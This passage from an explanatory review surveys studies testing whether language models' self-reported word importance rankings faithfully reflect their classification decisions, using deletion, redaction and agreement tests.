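The explainers generally beat random scores only when more than half of the text remained, which is a more worrying result for short word lists. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the models need more context to do the task or the explainers put the wrong words at the top. An ordinary deletion test removed the top-ranked tokens in steps of 5% and recorded how often the label changed. Value Zeroing had the best average for Llama, and raw attention had the best for Mistral. Huang and Chan acknowledge that Grad-ELLM's dense scores make its word ranking more sensitive to noise.

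### Asking the model which words mattered

A prompted model can also write the word ranking itself. This takes one reply and needs no access to gradients or probabilities, but the model generates the ranking as it does any other text, so the ranking may not match the computation behind the label. *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (2024) found that words extracted by models of 2 to 8 billion parameters correlated well with human judgement but did not necessarily describe the decision process fully or accurately.

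In *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023) made an early comparison of ChatGPT's word rankings with those of other explainers. They asked ChatGPT to classify film-review sentences and either score every word from −1 to 1 or name the most important ones, sometimes before giving the label and sometimes after. ChatGPT's rankings did about as well as those from leave-one-out and LIME on deletion-based measures, but differed greatly from both.

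The tie is weak evidence for ChatGPT's lists. Huang and colleagues had no access to the model's probabilities, so they had to ask it to state its confidence, and it tended to give coarse figures such as 0.8 or 1. If the stated figure is the same before and after a word is deleted, leave-one-out gives that word a score of 0, and the test can't detect the word's effect either. The coarse figures therefore put the rival explainers at a disadvantage and make the comparison less precise.

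Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, avoid confidence figures with a redaction test:

1. Ask the model to classify the text as positive, negative, neutral or unknown, and tell it that the text may contain redacted words. Keep only the texts that it classifies correctly.
2. Ask it to list the most important words, such that nobody could determine the sentiment without them.
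3. Replace those words in the text with a marker that indicates a redaction.
4. Start a new chat, so that the earlier conversation can't influence the answer, and repeat the first prompt with the redacted text. The list counts as faithful if the model can no longer classify the text.

The results depended on both model and task. The largest Llama 2 model gave faithful lists for simple artificial stories and for judging whether one passage follows from another, but not for film reviews. On film reviews, the much smaller Mistral 7B did far better than every other model. Rewording the prompts made little difference for the large Llama 2 model. Its results were also similar when the model did the redacting. Madsen and colleagues take this similarity as a sign that the marker was not causing the failures.

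The test is strict because the list has to include all the evidence. If a model with the film classifier's formula named only "superb", the rest of the review would still score 1 and count as positive, so the list would fail. If it named "superb" and "not", the score would fall to −2 and the model would answer "negative", so the list would fail again, even though a fall of 5 points is excellent on comprehensiveness. Only a list that also includes "bad" brings the score to 0. A model could also pass by naming every word. Madsen and colleagues recognize this possibility for redactions but did not see it happen. The test also doesn't check how the listed words are ranked.

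### Newer models

Tests on newer models are not much more encouraging. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) studied ChatGPT-5, Claude-4.6-Sonnet and Llama 3.1-8B on ten datasets. The task was to decide whether two records, such as two product listings, describe the same thing. They asked for scores for whole fields and for single words, using three prompts: a plain request, one that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and one with ten worked examples.

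Changing the prompt often changed the ranking. The Kendall correlation between rankings of the same record's fields under different prompts was mostly between 0 and 0.5 for Claude and Llama, and averaged about 0.6 for ChatGPT-5. Teofili and colleagues also ranked the fields by averaging the model's word scores within each field. This ranking often had a correlation near zero with the field ranking that the model gave directly.

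They also asked each model how to edit the records so that its answer would flip. On average, no more than 5% of the single words a model changed were among its own top-ranked words. Either the ranking or the proposed edit could be wrong, but a reader who saw both would get two different explanations of the decision.

To test faithfulness, Teofili and colleagues removed between 10% and 90% of the top-ranked items and measured how well the models still matched records. Explainers that query the model on altered records, including a relative of LIME, gave significantly more trustworthy results than the models' own lists. This measure is flawed because it tracks correct answers rather than the model's original answers. If a model got a pair wrong because of a misleading word, a faithful list would put that word first, and removing it could raise the score. This matters most for Llama, whose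 F1 score was about 0.6 on two of the datasets.

Self-reported lists can still save computation. Teofili and colleagues propose a hybrid that collects the top five words under each of the three prompts, keeps the five that recur most often, and runs an ordinary explainer on those alone. If their scores add up to too little, it adds more words. The hybrid gave results of similar quality with as little as a tenth of the computation. But it can miss an influential word that never appears in the model's lists if the listed words score high enough.

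Another objection is that word-removal tests don't suit self-explanations at all. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a language model can answer the same prompt differently on two runs, that removing a comma can change its answer, and that asking it for an explanation can lower its accuracy. The first two problems also affect leave-one-out, and a tester can measure them by repeating the original prompt and by redacting random words. Because of the third, if a model normally classifies without explaining, its lists should come from a separate request. Otherwise they may describe a decision it would not have made in normal use.

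*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion, that models' explanations help an observer predict their behaviour on structured classification tasks. It did not test word lists, so it doesn't contradict Teofili and colleagues. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) reports that quantization, which compresses a model by storing its weights with fewer digits, lowered the average faithfulness of prompted word attributions, especially in smaller models. A list that passed a test on the full model therefore needs another test on the compressed one.

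Training might improve the lists. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) builds training examples from the word that an attribution method finds most influential in each text. A model trained on these examples would also learn the method's mistakes.

### Agreement with a transparent classifier

*Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (Patil, 2025) compared a language model's explanations with the evidence used by interpretable classifiers. DeepSeek-R1 labeled more than 100,000 texts and explained each label in ordinary sentences. Patil trained linear classifiers on the same tasks. In a linear classifier, a word's contribution is its TF-IDF value times its weight, so one can easily list the five words that most support a class and the five that most oppose it. The table shows the share of those words that appeared in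 DeepSeek-R1's explanations, with logistic regression as the linear classifier.

| Dataset | Supporting, label correct | Supporting, label wrong | Opposing, label correct | Opposing, label wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity descriptions | 52% | 30% | 12% | 21% |
| AG News | 53% | 47% | 15% | 25% |
| IMDB | 28% | 21% | 13% | 20% |

When DeepSeek-R1 was right, its explanations mentioned more supporting words and fewer opposing ones. Patil concludes that explanations reflect predictive words in the text and are not purely invented afterwards.

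Part of the pattern may come from how the method defines its terms. According to the detailed description of the method, "supporting" and "opposing" refer to the class that the linear classifier predicts. If the linear classifier correctly labels a review positive and DeepSeek-R1 wrongly labels it negative, DeepSeek-R1's explanation for its label will naturally mention words like "dull", which count as opposing. The table would then show mainly that DeepSeek-R1's explanations match its labels.

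Patil states that the comparison measures agreement with outside evidence, not faithfulness to the language model's own reasoning. The film review shows how much the two can differ. A linear classifier that treats "bad" as negative would count it as opposing evidence, because it has no term for "not bad". An explanation that cited "not bad" would therefore score lower on agreement, although the phrase adds a point to the film classifier's score. One that cited only "superb" would agree perfectly but omit the word with the largest leave-one-out score. Agreement is also easy to achieve without knowing anything about the model, since most people could guess which words a sentiment classifier would pick.

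Patil's check on AG News indicates more directly whether DeepSeek-R1 used the linear classifier's words. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy was 84.7% on the full texts, 84.75% after removing the linear classifier's top supporting words, and 85.37% after removing random words. Losing the words that mattered most to the linear classifier therefore made almost no difference to DeepSeek-R1's accuracy.
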